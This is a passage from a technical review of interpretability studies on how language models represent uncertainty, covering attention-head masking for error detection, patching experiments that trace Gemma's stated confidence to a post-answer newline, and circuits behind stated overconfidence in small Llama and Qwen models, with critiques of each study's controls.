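| CoQA (passage) | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| SQuAD (passage) | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.65 |
| BabiQA (short stories) | 0.66 / 0.48 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.59 |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

ASMI scores higher in 10 of the 12 combinations with a supplied text and in none of the four without one. Many of the gains are small, and the two largest are mostly due to the comparison score performing poorly. That score penalises length, so it does badly on SQuAD, where 28.5 per cent of Llama 2's answers were blank and its wrong answers were much shorter than its correct ones. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, scores 0.73 for Llama 2 and 0.81 for Mistral on the same answers, compared with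 ASMI's 0.69 and 0.83.

Llama 2's poor result on BabiQA has a different cause. Masking heads hardly changed its predictions, and the average disagreement was 0.002 for both correct and wrong answers. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.017 for correct answers and 0.045 for wrong ones. A model can therefore give wrong answers that masking hardly changes, at least in the layer that the researchers masked.

To check whether ASMI adds anything to the output probabilities, they removed the part of its score that the answer's probability and entropy could predict, then tested whether the remainder still separated wrong answers from right ones. In the two Qwen models, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.59 and 0.60 on BabiQA and 0.55 and 0.52 on CoQA, although the 0.52 is not clearly better than chance. On SQuAD, it was 0.54 in the larger model. In the smaller one, it was 0.55 with one set of random masks and 0.50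 with another. On TriviaQA, it was at chance in both models. ASMI seems to add a little information when the answer comes from a text.

The added information is most useful for confident answers. The researchers took the half of Qwen3 4B's answers with the highest probabilities, then used either ASMI or entropy to choose half of those to discard.

| Dataset | Errors among confident answers | After discarding by ASMI | After discarding by entropy |
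|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

In some of the confident BabiQA errors, the model still gave the wrong answer "bedroom" under most masks but gave the correct answer "garden" under a minority of them, which an ordinary run does not reveal. However, ASMI's advantage over entropy on BabiQA and CoQA comes from few cases. Each dataset has 1,000 questions, and among the 250 answers that remain after discarding, ASMI left nine fewer errors than entropy. In another test on BabiQA, each score caught some errors that the other missed, in about equal numbers.

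The four datasets differ in more than whether they supply a text, so Kim and colleagues also ran SQuAD with the passages removed. The gap between ASMI and the answer's probability was −0.034 with the passages, where the confidence interval includes zero, and −0.054 without them, where it doesn't. They conclude that the contrast between supplied text and recall reappears within a single dataset, but this test gives that contrast very little support. The gap changed by only 0.02, and the two intervals overlap over most of their length. Removing the passages also cut the average answer quality from 0.87 to 0.11 on a scale up to 1, so almost every answer was then bad.

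The explanation in terms of heads and MLP blocks has a further gap, because ASMI never masks anything but heads. If disturbing an MLP block in the same layer gave the same results, fragility would have no special link to attention. Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DUD*, made a related comparison. They added random noise to the vectors of the input tokens, then restored either the attention output or the MLP output of one layer at a time and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. Most restorations lowered it further, apparently because one clean component doesn't fit with the corrupted rest. They took a large drop as a sign of fragility and trained a small neural network to predict errors from the drops in all layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was:

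| Drops used | SQuAD (passage) | TriviaQA (no passage) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.835 | 0.739 |
| MLP blocks only | 0.851 | 0.745 |
| Both | 0.896 | 0.803 |

The attention and MLP scores predict wrong answers nearly equally well on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, and both do worse on TriviaQA. If attention were the fragile part when a model uses a text and MLP blocks were the fragile part when it recalls a fact, the attention score would be the better predictor on SQuAD and the MLP score on TriviaQA. In layer 24, the MLP score was even the better predictor on SQuAD. When only the attention score was unusual, 28 per cent of answers were wrong, compared with 62 per cent when only the MLP score was.

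Bu and colleagues disturb the input instead of individual heads, and they train their detector on labelled answers, so their results don't refute the explanation for ASMI. But the results make it plausible that errors on supplied texts are associated with many kinds of fragility, and that masking heads is one of several ways to detect it.

### Which heads a prediction depends on

The random masks also allow an estimate for each head, because every head is absent in some passes and present in others. For each pass, Kim and colleagues measure how far the prediction lies from the average prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

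$$d^{(s)} = \sum_v p^{(s)}(v)\,\log\frac{p^{(s)}(v)}{\bar p(v)}$$

The criticality of head $h$ for this token is the difference between two averages of $d$:

$$\hat\beta_h = \text{average } d \text{ with head } h \text{ masked} \;-\; \text{average } d \text{ with head } h \text{ in place}$$

Suppose the model is certain of "bedroom" when one head is present and certain of "garden" when it is absent, and no other head matters. The head is absent in 15 per cent of passes, so the average prediction is 0.85 for "bedroom" and 0.15 for "garden". A pass without the head lies $\log_2(1/0.15)$ = 2.74 bits from the average, and a pass with it lies 0.23 bits away. The head's criticality is 2.50 bits, and every other head has a criticality of zero, apart from noise.

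The average of $d$ over all passes equals the disagreement MI from before, which ASMI uses as its score. Criticality therefore indicates which heads account for that score.

The researchers used 300 passes for this analysis because 40 give noisy estimates for single heads. They ran it on Qwen3 4B with 500 questions from each dataset, which gave between 1,089 and 7,374 answer tokens. They set negative criticalities to zero, converted the rest to shares and calculated the effective number of heads. For the tokens with the highest disagreement, it was 9.7 on CoQA, 9.1 on SQuAD and 9.6 on both BabiQA and TriviaQA. They conclude that criticality is "distributed across about ten heads rather than concentrated on a few".

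### Ten heads or no information

The number ten is also about what this calculation gives when no head matters at all. The following check is not in the paper.

Suppose that none of the 32 heads has any real effect on a token, so that each $\hat\beta_h$ is pure noise, independent of the others and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. About half of the estimates are negative and become zero. Let $X = \max(\hat\beta, 0)$ be what remains. Its average is

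$$E[X] = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty x\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The average of $X^2$ is $\sigma^2/2$, because the positive half of a symmetric distribution supplies half of its variance. The effective number of heads is the squared sum of the $X$ values divided by the sum of their squares, so for $H$ heads

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\big(H\,\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}\big)^2}{H\,\sigma^2/2} = \frac{H}{\pi}.$$

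The size of the noise cancels out. For 32 heads the result is 10.2, slightly above the four reported values.

The factor of $\pi$ depends on the noise being normal. Noise spread evenly between two limits would give 12 heads, and symmetric noise with heavier tails (a double exponential distribution) would give 8. The real noise probably isn't quite symmetric, since a few masks that change the prediction drastically can dominate a head's average, and this would tend to lower the number of heads. Noise could therefore easily produce values between 9.1 and 9.7, which would also explain why four quite different datasets give almost the same result.

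The heads may still have an effect, but different patterns of effects can produce similar effective numbers. If ten heads had equal effects far above the noise and the others had none, the formula would give 10. If one head had an effect three times the standard deviation of the noise and the other 31 had none, it would give about 9.3. But if all 32 heads had equal effects as large as the noise, it would give 19 or 20. A result just below 10.2 is therefore no evidence for ten heads in particular, and it is slight evidence against a signal shared evenly by the whole layer.

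Kim and colleagues knew that noise alone produces some concentration, and they calculated a second score that corrects for it. For each token, they kept the 300 masks and the 300 distances but shuffled which distance belonged to which mask. Shuffling destroys any real link between heads and predictions while leaving the noise much as it was. They repeated this 1,000 times and expressed the real concentration, $\sum_h p_h^2$ for shares $p_h$, relative to the shuffled results:

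$$z = \frac{\text{real concentration} - \text{average shuffled concentration}}{\text{standard deviation of shuffled concentration}}$$

If shuffling gives an average concentration of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a token with an actual concentration of 0.14 gets a $z$ of 2. A token with no real head effects should get about 0, whatever the shape of the noise, and one that depends evenly on many heads can get a negative value. This makes $z$ better evidence than the raw number of heads. The paper reports how $z$ varies with uncertainty but not its typical size, so we can't tell from the results how many heads affect an uncertain token.

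Disagreement varies only weakly with $z$. The rank correlation was 0.09 on CoQA, 0.14 on SQuAD and 0.14 on BabiQA, but −0.10 on TriviaQA. All four confidence intervals exclude zero, but even a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in rank. Uncertain tokens therefore depend on slightly fewer heads than stable ones when the model answers from a text, and on slightly more when it recalls a fact.

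Concentration correlated much more strongly with uncertainty higher up in the model. On CoQA, the correlation rose from 0.09 in the usual layer to 0.44 in the layer four from the top. The increase may be because fewer components come after that layer to dilute or repair the loss of a head. So the best evidence that a few heads are critical comes from a different layer than the one used for the claim about ten heads.

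### Ablating the most critical heads

As a more direct test, the researchers took the 200 tokens with the highest disagreement in each dataset and the 200 with the lowest. They ablated each token's most critical heads and counted how often the model's preferred token changed. For the high-disagreement tokens, the percentages were:

| Heads ablated | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
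| 1 | 16 | 14 | 25 | 22 |
| 2 | 33 | 19 | 32 | 35 |
| 4 | 36 | 19 | 41 | 57 |
| 8 | 43 | 25 | 42 | 63 |
| 16 | 43 | 25 | 31 | 61 |

Even removing 16 heads changed at most 1 per cent of predictions for the low-disagreement tokens. Kim and colleagues say the contrast confirms that identifiable heads carry the fragility.

Much of the contrast follows from the choice of tokens. Tokens count as high-disagreement if their predictions changed a lot under random masking of the same layer, and as low-disagreement if their predictions hardly changed in 300 attempts. Masking heads in that layer again should therefore change more predictions in the high-disagreement group, whichever heads are masked.

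The groups also differ in how close the top candidates are in probability. On low-disagreement tokens, the leading candidate has more than 99 per cent of the probability. For another token to overtake it, the difference between their logits must change by at least 4.6. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a change of just over 0.2 is enough, and slight general damage could cause that.

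The usual control, ablating random heads on the same tokens, is missing. The paper compares only uncertain tokens with stable ones.

The table hints that the ranking contains information. If the ranking were pure noise, the most critical heads would be a random selection, and removing 16 of them should do considerably more damage than removing eight. Instead, the rate stays the same on two datasets and falls on the other two. On the three datasets with a supplied text, removing two heads produces about three quarters as many changes as removing eight. This suggests that each token depends mainly on a few heads rather than equally on ten. But without the control, it is hard to know how many of those changes would have come from removing any two heads.

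TriviaQA has the highest rates when two or more heads are masked, so predictions recalled from memory are at least as fragile as the others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recall depends little on attention. Kim and colleagues accept that recall is fragile. They argue that fragility accompanies errors when the answer comes from a text, but that in recall, right and wrong answers are about equally fragile once the model's output confidence is taken into account.

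Even a well-controlled result would identify heads that the answer depends on, such as one that copies "bedroom" to the end of the prompt in BabiQA, and these don't necessarily carry a signal about uncertainty. The estimates also apply to one token at a time, so the critical heads can differ from one answer to the next. A stable group of uncertainty heads would have to recur across questions, and the effective number and the rates of change don't measure that.

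### Why pairs of heads remain out of reach

ASMI's criticality estimate can't distinguish redundant copies from interactions, which single ablations also confuse. Although ASMI removes several heads at once, the estimate averages over which other heads are removed.

If two heads hold copies of the same information, the answer changes from "bedroom" to "garden" only when both are masked. At the masking rate of 15 per cent, each head then has a criticality of 0.82 bits. If the answer instead needs both heads, it changes when either is masked, and each has a criticality of 1.17 bits. In both cases the heads have equal shares and the effective number is 2, as it is for two heads that make equal separate contributions, so the shares and the effective number don't distinguish three of the four ways in which heads can carry a signal.

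Telling them apart requires comparing passes in which both heads are masked with passes in which only one is. But any two given heads are masked together in only 2.25 per cent of passes (0.15 × 0.15). In 40 passes, this happens 0.9 times on average, and about 40 per cent of pairs are never masked together. Kim and colleagues calculate that they would need about 410 passes to be reasonably sure of masking each of the 496 pairs at least once, which was more than they could run.

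The head-level analysis comes closer with its 300 passes, which mask each pair of heads in the same layer together about seven times, but that is still too few for a reliable estimate on a single token. If the distances vary equally in all passes, the estimate of an interaction would be 2.8 times as noisy as the estimate of a single head's criticality, which is already hard to separate from noise. Masking more heads per pass would mask each pair together more often but also cause more general damage. More passes wouldn't help with pairs of heads in different layers, because ASMI disturbs only one layer at a time.

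## Tracing stated confidence to token positions and layers

ASMI disturbs heads, and its results don't show at which token a model forms its uncertainty. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) instead changed everything a model held at one token position in one layer, without separating the heads. They measured the model's stated confidence.

Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They showed it each trivia question with its earlier answer, followed by a list of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It had to choose one without writing out any reasoning. The model had answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

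The two most important positions in this prompt are the newline directly after the answer and the colon at its end, where the model produces its rating.

### On request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues' just-in-time hypothesis is that the model assesses its answer only when it has to give a rating, by attending from the final colon to the question and the answer. The rival hypothesis, cached retrieval, is that the model assesses the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at a nearby token position and retrieves it when giving the rating.

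The newline can help decide between them because it comes before the instructions about confidence. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so those instructions can't affect the newline's state. If that state still affects the rating in a way specific to confidence, the model must have stored something relevant before the request.

These experiments test whether the model stores confidence after reading a finished answer in the prompt and before any request for a rating. They don't quite show that it assesses answers while writing them. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading and writing produce identical states, which is true if all the preceding text is the same, but here the text differed. When the model first wrote the answers, the prompt began with the confidence instructions. The later prompt began by presenting an answer as one the model gave before, which may itself lead the model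 to assess it.

### Steering and restoring the newline

To find a direction for confidence, the researchers averaged the residual stream over 25 questions that the model had rated "Almost certain" and over 25 that it had rated "No chance", then subtracted one average from the other. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They steered the model by adding this direction, or its reverse, to the residual stream at one token position in one layer. The added vector was 6 or 15 per cent as long as the residual stream vector.

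Steering changed the ratings most in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. This order fits the idea that the model stores confidence first and retrieves it later. Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline or at an earlier colon within the instructions. It did change the ratings at the last token of the answer, but the researchers left that token out of most later experiments because it carries the answer as well as any judgement about it.

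They also tested the colon just before the answer. Steering, restoring or ablating it had no effect, and its state contained much less information about the rating. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict correctness from the end of the question, so a model may well have a useful signal before it answers. But Gemma's stated confidence does not seem to depend on a judgement stored just before the answer.

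For activation patching, the researchers took 200 questions with high ratings and replaced the answer tokens' vectors, before the first layer, with averages from other questions. The ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the newline's original state in one layer at a time. At layer 25, this recovered 24.3 per cent of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4 per cent for the next token. If the average rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, the patch would raise it to about 0.24. That average could mean that every rating rose a little or that about a quarter returned to normal.

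Restoring the hidden state at the final colon recovered nearly all of the model's stated confidence, but only after layer 30. High recovery there is expected because the model computes its rating directly from that state.

Mean ablation had similar results. Replacing the newline's state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly in layer 25. Ablating the final colon disrupted them after layer 30, and ablating the token after the newline had no effect. General damage is unlikely to explain the difference between the newline and the next token, because the interventions changed both by similar amounts.

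The ablation's effect on confidence is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues say that an average of high and low states doesn't represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". But in their experiment, steering along a single direction raised or lowered ratings gradually, and the average state lies in the middle of that direction. Ablation may therefore push ratings towards the middle. The two metrics they used here, the change in the logits and the share of ratings that changed, can't show whether it did.

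### Swapping states between questions

Restoring the newline's state could bring back the answer itself, not just a judgement about it. To separate the two, the researchers copied the newline's state from one question into another, leaving the second question and its answer unchanged. In some pairs, both questions had high ratings or both had low ones, and in others the ratings differed. They matched the pairs by question and answer length.

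Copying from a low-confidence question lowered high ratings, and copying from a high-confidence question raised low ones. Both shifts exceeded the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar ratings, and they were largest in layer 26. Swaps at the next token had no such effect. Quirke's clock-time head failed a similar comparison.

The swaps show that the newline doesn't affect ratings only through details unrelated to confidence. They don't show that the newline holds a finished judgement. Questions with low ratings probably concern more obscure subjects, and more of their answers will be wrong. The newline might, for instance, encode how familiar the subject is, and later layers might turn this into a rating. The experiment also had only 221 low-confidence questions to fill 400 trials, so some had to be reused.

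### Beyond token probabilities

A model could form its rating simply from how probable its answer tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with six summaries of those probabilities: the average, minimum, maximum and variance of their logarithms, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained only 10 per cent of the variance in stated confidence. They then added the newline's state to the regression and calculated

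$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{probabilities}}.$$

At layer 40, the difference was 0.38, so the state and the probabilities together explained about 48 per cent. By comparison, the confidence the model stated when it first answered explained 40 per cent of the variance in its later ratings.

The newline contains information about the rating that these six summaries lack. Some of it might still come from the model's output probabilities, because the summaries leave out the entropy over the whole vocabulary and the agreement among sampled answers. Layer 40 is also well past the layers where changing the newline had the largest effects, so information that a probe can find there may no longer influence the rating. For example, a probe could also predict confidence from the token after the newline, but no intervention there worked.

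The researchers take the additional information as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Part of the extra information stored at the newline may be how likely the model is to commit to its answer, which is related to whether the answer is correct but not the same. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran let models decide, after rating an answer, whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and dataset, confidence stated in words predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was typically 0.13 higher. For token probabilities, the difference was typically 0.02. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the state after the answer predicted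 the decision before the model was told it would have to make one, and reflected the decision more than it reflected correctness.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Only attention can carry information from the answer to the newline and from there to the final colon. The researchers traced these routes by zeroing the attention weights from one position to another and counting how often the rating changed.

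They used two prompts. The long one lists the ten classes and has more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the final colon. The short one asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has far fewer.

| Attention blocked | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | both | about 10% |
| Final colon to question and answer | both | about 10% |
| Final colon to newline | short | about 21% |
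| Newline to answer | short | about 20% |
| All later tokens to newline | long | 20% |
| All tokens to the last answer token | long | 50% |
| All tokens except the newline to the last answer token | long | 20% |
| All tokens to the whole answer | long | 70% |
| All tokens except the newline to the whole answer | long | 40% |

With the short prompt, information evidently moves from the answer to the newline, and from there to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to factual recall, in which a model gathers facts about a person at the end of the name and later extracts the one it needs. With the long prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect. They suggest that the information instead travels through the instruction tokens, which would explain why cutting all later tokens off from the newline did change ratings.

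Their conclusion that the results rule out just-in-time computation is too strong. They base it on the finding that the colon does not need direct access to the question and answer. But if the colon could get the same information from either the answer or the newline, blocking one route would change little. A better test would block both routes together and compare the result with blocking only the newline. The model could also assess the answer at the instruction tokens, which come after the request for a rating and can attend to the answer directly. This too would be computation on request. The last row of the table is consistent with this possibility, since even when the newline could attend to the whole answer, preventing all other tokens from doing so changed 40 per cent of ratings.

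The blocking experiments locate the layers less precisely than the patching does. With the short prompt, the researchers blocked 12 consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline had the largest effect when the window was centered on layers 30 to 36, so the layers responsible could lie anywhere from about 24 to 42. For the newline's attention to the answer, the effect peaked with the window centered on layers 22 to 28, which gives a range of about 16 to 34. The two ranges overlap, but the shift between them still supports the idea that the newline attends to the answer before the colon attends to the newline.

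### Qwen and Magistral

The newline's effects also came before the final colon's when Gemma rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The order was the same in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect there than in Gemma.

Stated confidence is a poorer measure in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90 per cent of the time when asked only for a percentage. Giving Qwen a list of classes seems to have helped, because the researchers could compare questions it rated "Likely" with ones it rated "Unlikely". But those classes stand for probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35, which are much closer together than Gemma's extremes. Qwen's ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than Gemma's, with an AUROC of 0.65.

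Magistral Small 24B, a 40-layer model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. After the researchers corrupted the question, reasoning and answer, restoring the newline after the answer recovered a substantial part of the confidence. Swaps also worked, mainly by raising low ratings. But ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the token after it.

The signal is enough to restore the behaviour but isn't needed for it, which is consistent with redundant copies at different token positions. Probes support this explanation, since they could predict the rating from many points in the written reasoning, and best from its final token. However, Magistral rated about 92 per cent of its answers "Almost certain", so these results depend on a small and unusual set of low-confidence questions.

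### A few positions, but no particular heads

In Gemma, the experiments found that activations at a particular token influence stated confidence, mainly in layers 21 to 26. But every intervention at that token except steering replaced its whole vector of 5,376 numbers. That vector includes what all earlier layers added, so an effect that peaks in layer 25 doesn't mean that layer 25 produces the signal. The effect may peak there because the signal is nearly complete and later tokens haven't yet received it through attention.

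The blocking experiments don't identify heads either, because they cut a connection in all the heads of a layer at once. Kumaran and colleagues leave the search for the heads that link the newline to the colon to future work. (Zhao and colleagues did look for individual components, but for those that inflate stated confidence.)

Their results would make such a search easier. A researcher can use the steering direction at the newline as the direction $u$ when calculating each head's direct contribution. At the final colon, the researcher could repeat the swap between high-confidence and low-confidence questions with one head's output at a time. These tests would also need to include MLP blocks, since an MLP block may form the judgement.

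### Why only part of the confidence returns

Restoring the newline brought back only a quarter of Gemma's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this partly to the corrupted answer, which was still affecting every other position, and add that model behaviour usually arises from many overlapping mechanisms. They suggest that ablation had only a partial effect because other layers carry some of the signal or other routes compensate.

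Earlier layers can't explain the missing recovery at the newline, because the state restored in layer 25 already includes their contributions. The remaining possibilities call for different experiments:

| Possible reason for the shortfall | Change that should restore much more |
|---|---|
| Later layers add information from the corrupted answer to the newline | Hold the newline at its original values in every layer from 25 onwards |
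| Later tokens read the corrupted answer and counteract the newline | Restore the newline and block those tokens' attention to the answer |
| Other positions hold part of the signal | Restore those positions together with the newline |

Restoring the other positions would also undo any effect the corrupted answer had on them. An improvement from restoring them would therefore point to a signal stored there only if blocking their attention to the answer had not helped.

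The blocking results with the long prompt suggest that tokens other than the newline also contribute independently. In one condition no token could read the answer, and in another only the newline could, so no corrupted answer counteracted the newline's effect. Letting the newline read the answer reduced the share of changed ratings from 70 to 40 per cent. Since about 10 per cent changed even in the control, the newline accounted for roughly half of the effect. However, a share of changed ratings is not directly comparable with a share of recovered confidence.

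In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran a joint ablation on a related task. They asked Gemma 3 27B whether its own trivia answers were correct and used d′ to measure how well its "yes" and "no" replies separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning no separation. Corrupting the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74 per cent of the loss. This recovery is far larger than for stated confidence, perhaps because a yes-or-no reply needs less information than a choice among ten classes.

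Ablating the newline alone changed d′ by at most 0.06 in any layer. In layer 27, ablating the last answer token lowered d′ from 1.20 to 0.82, and ablating both tokens lowered it to 0.31. The joint loss of 0.89 exceeds the sum of the separate losses by at least 0.45, a sign of redundancy. But the last answer token carries part of the answer, so the newline may be compensating for lost information about the answer rather than for a lost judgement. A researcher studying stated confidence could avoid this problem by ablating the newline and the instruction tokens after it, since none of these are part of the answer.

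## Stated overconfidence: attention heads in one model, MLP blocks in another

Kumaran and colleagues traced stated confidence to token positions but did not separate the components that produce it. Zhao and colleagues looked for those components in two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, to find out why such models state high confidence in wrong answers. The component with the largest effect was an attention head in Llama and an MLP block in Qwen.

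### Swapping the answer

The model answers a question, then rates its confidence with a whole number from 0 to 99. The questions come from PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame), NQOpen (questions people typed into Google) and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers ran the rating prompt twice, once with the model's own answer and once with the correct answer.

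Because the model can choose among a hundred numbers, there is no single token whose logit would show its confidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare two groups of numbers at the last token of the prompt:

$$L = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} \text{logit}(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} \text{logit}(c)$$

The high group $\mathcal{H}$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and the low group $\mathcal{L}$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If a number has several tokens, only the first is used. For example, if the logits average 14 for the high numbers and 4 for the low ones, the gap $L$ is 10.

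On PopQA, changes in this gap correlated with changes in the stated number at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. The gap therefore accounts for about two thirds of the variation in Qwen and a little over half in Llama.

The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by how the swap changed the gap. They searched for components only in cases where the model had been confident and the true answer sharply lowered the gap. Including cases where the gap rose would have let opposite effects cancel out. The effect size therefore describes cases chosen for a strong response, not wrong answers in general.

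It may seem odd that a model becomes less confident when the answer is right. A control on Qwen and PopQA suggests that the truth of the new answer hardly matters:

| What replaced the model's answer | Average change in the gap | Top ten components in common with the main search |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the true answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer of the same type | −7.71 | 10 |
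| Unrelated answer of the same length | −8.68 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the components respond to whether the model committed to the answer, and respond little to whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, discussed earlier, found a similar pattern in models' behaviour.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models assign up to 26 per cent more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as a user's. This effect can't explain the swap, because both answers appear in the model's own turn. Confidence may differ there simply because the model assigns a higher probability to its original answer.

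In that case, the drop is reasonable. If a model's answer is that one person directed a film, its confidence should be lower when the prompt names someone else. The components may then carry ordinary confidence, which counts as overconfidence here only because the researchers kept questions the model got wrong. Repeating the search on correct answers, with a wrong answer swapped in, would show whether justified confidence depends on the same components.

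### The components with the largest effects

To find candidate components, the researchers used a version of attribution patching that scores each connection from one component's output to a later component's input. They averaged the gradient over five steps between the two runs, which reduces the error where a component's effect levels off. They then summed the scores of each component's connections to get its overall score.

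They then tested the ten highest-scoring components by resample ablation, replacing their outputs at the last token with those from the run with the true answer. In the table, M30 is the MLP block of layer 30, counting from 0.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effects when ablated alone | L14H3, M27, L13H18 | M30, M35, M26 |
| Heads among the ten highest scores | 2 on every dataset | 1 on PopQA, 2 on the others |
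| Components in the top ten on all three datasets | 7 | 8 |

The paper reports single ablations on two datasets, PopQA and NQOpen. The largest effects in Llama ranked in the same order on both. In Qwen, M30 had the largest effect on both.

The models differ less than the first row suggests. Llama's top ten also contains eight MLP blocks, and Qwen's contains almost as many heads as Llama's. The difference is in how high the heads rank.

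The components being ranked also differ in size. Each MLP block counts as one component, while a layer's attention is split into 16 heads in Qwen and 24 in Llama. If each of the 16 heads in a Qwen layer had a tenth of the effect of that layer's MLP block, their total effect would be 1.6 times the block's, but no single head would rank near the top. Ablating all of a layer's heads together would give a fairer comparison.

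Attention heads must also be involved in Qwen, because only attention can carry the difference between the two answers to the last token position. MLP blocks may dominate the results because many heads each bring part of the information or a redundant copy of it, and the blocks then turn it into a preference for high or low numbers. In Llama, more of the information seems to pass through one head, L14H3.

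Qwen's heads also matter more in the cases the researchers set aside. When they repeated the search on questions where the true answer raised the model's confidence, the highest-scoring components were mostly heads, including L26H3, L28H4 and L35H3. None of the top ten were in the original top ten. They take this as evidence that the first set is specific to overconfidence. MLP blocks therefore dominate in Qwen for only one kind of response to the swap. A useful uncertainty signal would behave more like the other kind, in which the true answer raises confidence.

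### Early MLP blocks that score high and do nothing

In Llama, several early MLP blocks scored high on attribution, and M0 came first or second on every dataset. But ablating any one of M0, M1 or M2 on PopQA, or any one of M0, M3 or M4 on NQOpen, didn't lower the gap. Zhao and colleagues call these blocks relay nodes, which pass information along without being bottlenecks.

The scoring method may be partly responsible. An early block connects to nearly every later component, so the sum of its connection scores can be high even if each connection matters little. Attribution patching also has its own errors, which Zhang and Wang trace mainly to non-linear steps after the component.

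Another possible reason is the token position. The ablation replaced outputs only at the last token. In the first layers, attention has had little opportunity to carry information about the answer to that position, so an early block's output there is probably almost the same in both runs, and swapping it changes almost nothing. The block could still be essential at the answer's tokens. Repeating the ablation at those tokens would test this.

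### How compact the circuit is

The researchers also tested the highest-scoring connections as a group. Qwen has 527,743 connections in their scheme and Llama has 693,267. Keeping only the top 3,000 preserved more than 70 per cent of the difference that the swap makes, and the curves levelled off above 85 per cent as they kept more. Removing the top 3,000 had these effects:

| Model and dataset | Gap before | Reduction | Share lost |
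|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 10.05 | 7.92 | 78.8% |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 9.68 | 7.25 | 74.9% |
| Llama, PopQA | 4.79 | 3.56 | 74.3% |
| Llama, NQOpen | 4.55 | 3.37 | 74.1% |

These shares are relative to the whole gap, which even swapping the answer doesn't fully close, so the remaining quarter needn't mean that other routes carry the signal. For Qwen on PopQA, the swap lowered the gap by 8.50 in one of the paper's tests and 7.07 in another, so removing the connections did about as much as changing the answer.

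Although 3,000 connections are less than 0.6 per cent of the total, they would be enough to give each of Qwen's 576 heads and 36 MLP blocks nearly five. The result therefore shows that most connections are unnecessary, which is a weaker claim than saying most components are.

The overlap between datasets is good evidence that the result isn't specific to one set of questions. In the larger Qwen2.5 7B, nine of the top ten components were the same on PopQA and NQOpen, and again almost all were MLP blocks in the second half of the model. But components that recur across datasets may matter for many kinds of tasks. Li and Subramani found 14 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B that mattered to all six of their unrelated tasks.

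Zhao and colleagues partly answer this by searching Qwen for the components behind the factual answer itself, using the same questions and method. The two top-ten lists shared three components, a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components on either list) of 0.18. The connection scores were almost uncorrelated. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with the claim in *SCIURus* that uncertainty and factual recall share circuits.

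The two findings can both be true because they concern different measures. Teplica and colleagues trained a probe to predict correctness, while Zhao and colleagues study the number a model states, which may leave out much of what such a probe can detect. The comparison also does not show whether the late MLP blocks are specific to confidence or help choose any number. Asking the model to rate something else from 0 to 99, such as how famous a person is, would be a closer control.

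### Single effects of 20.3 and a joint effect of 8.5

Ablating each of Qwen's top ten components alone on PopQA produced reductions in the gap that add up to about 20.3. Ablating all ten together reduced it by only 8.5. In the notation used earlier, where $I$ is the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses,

$$I \approx 8.5 - 20.3 = -11.8.$$

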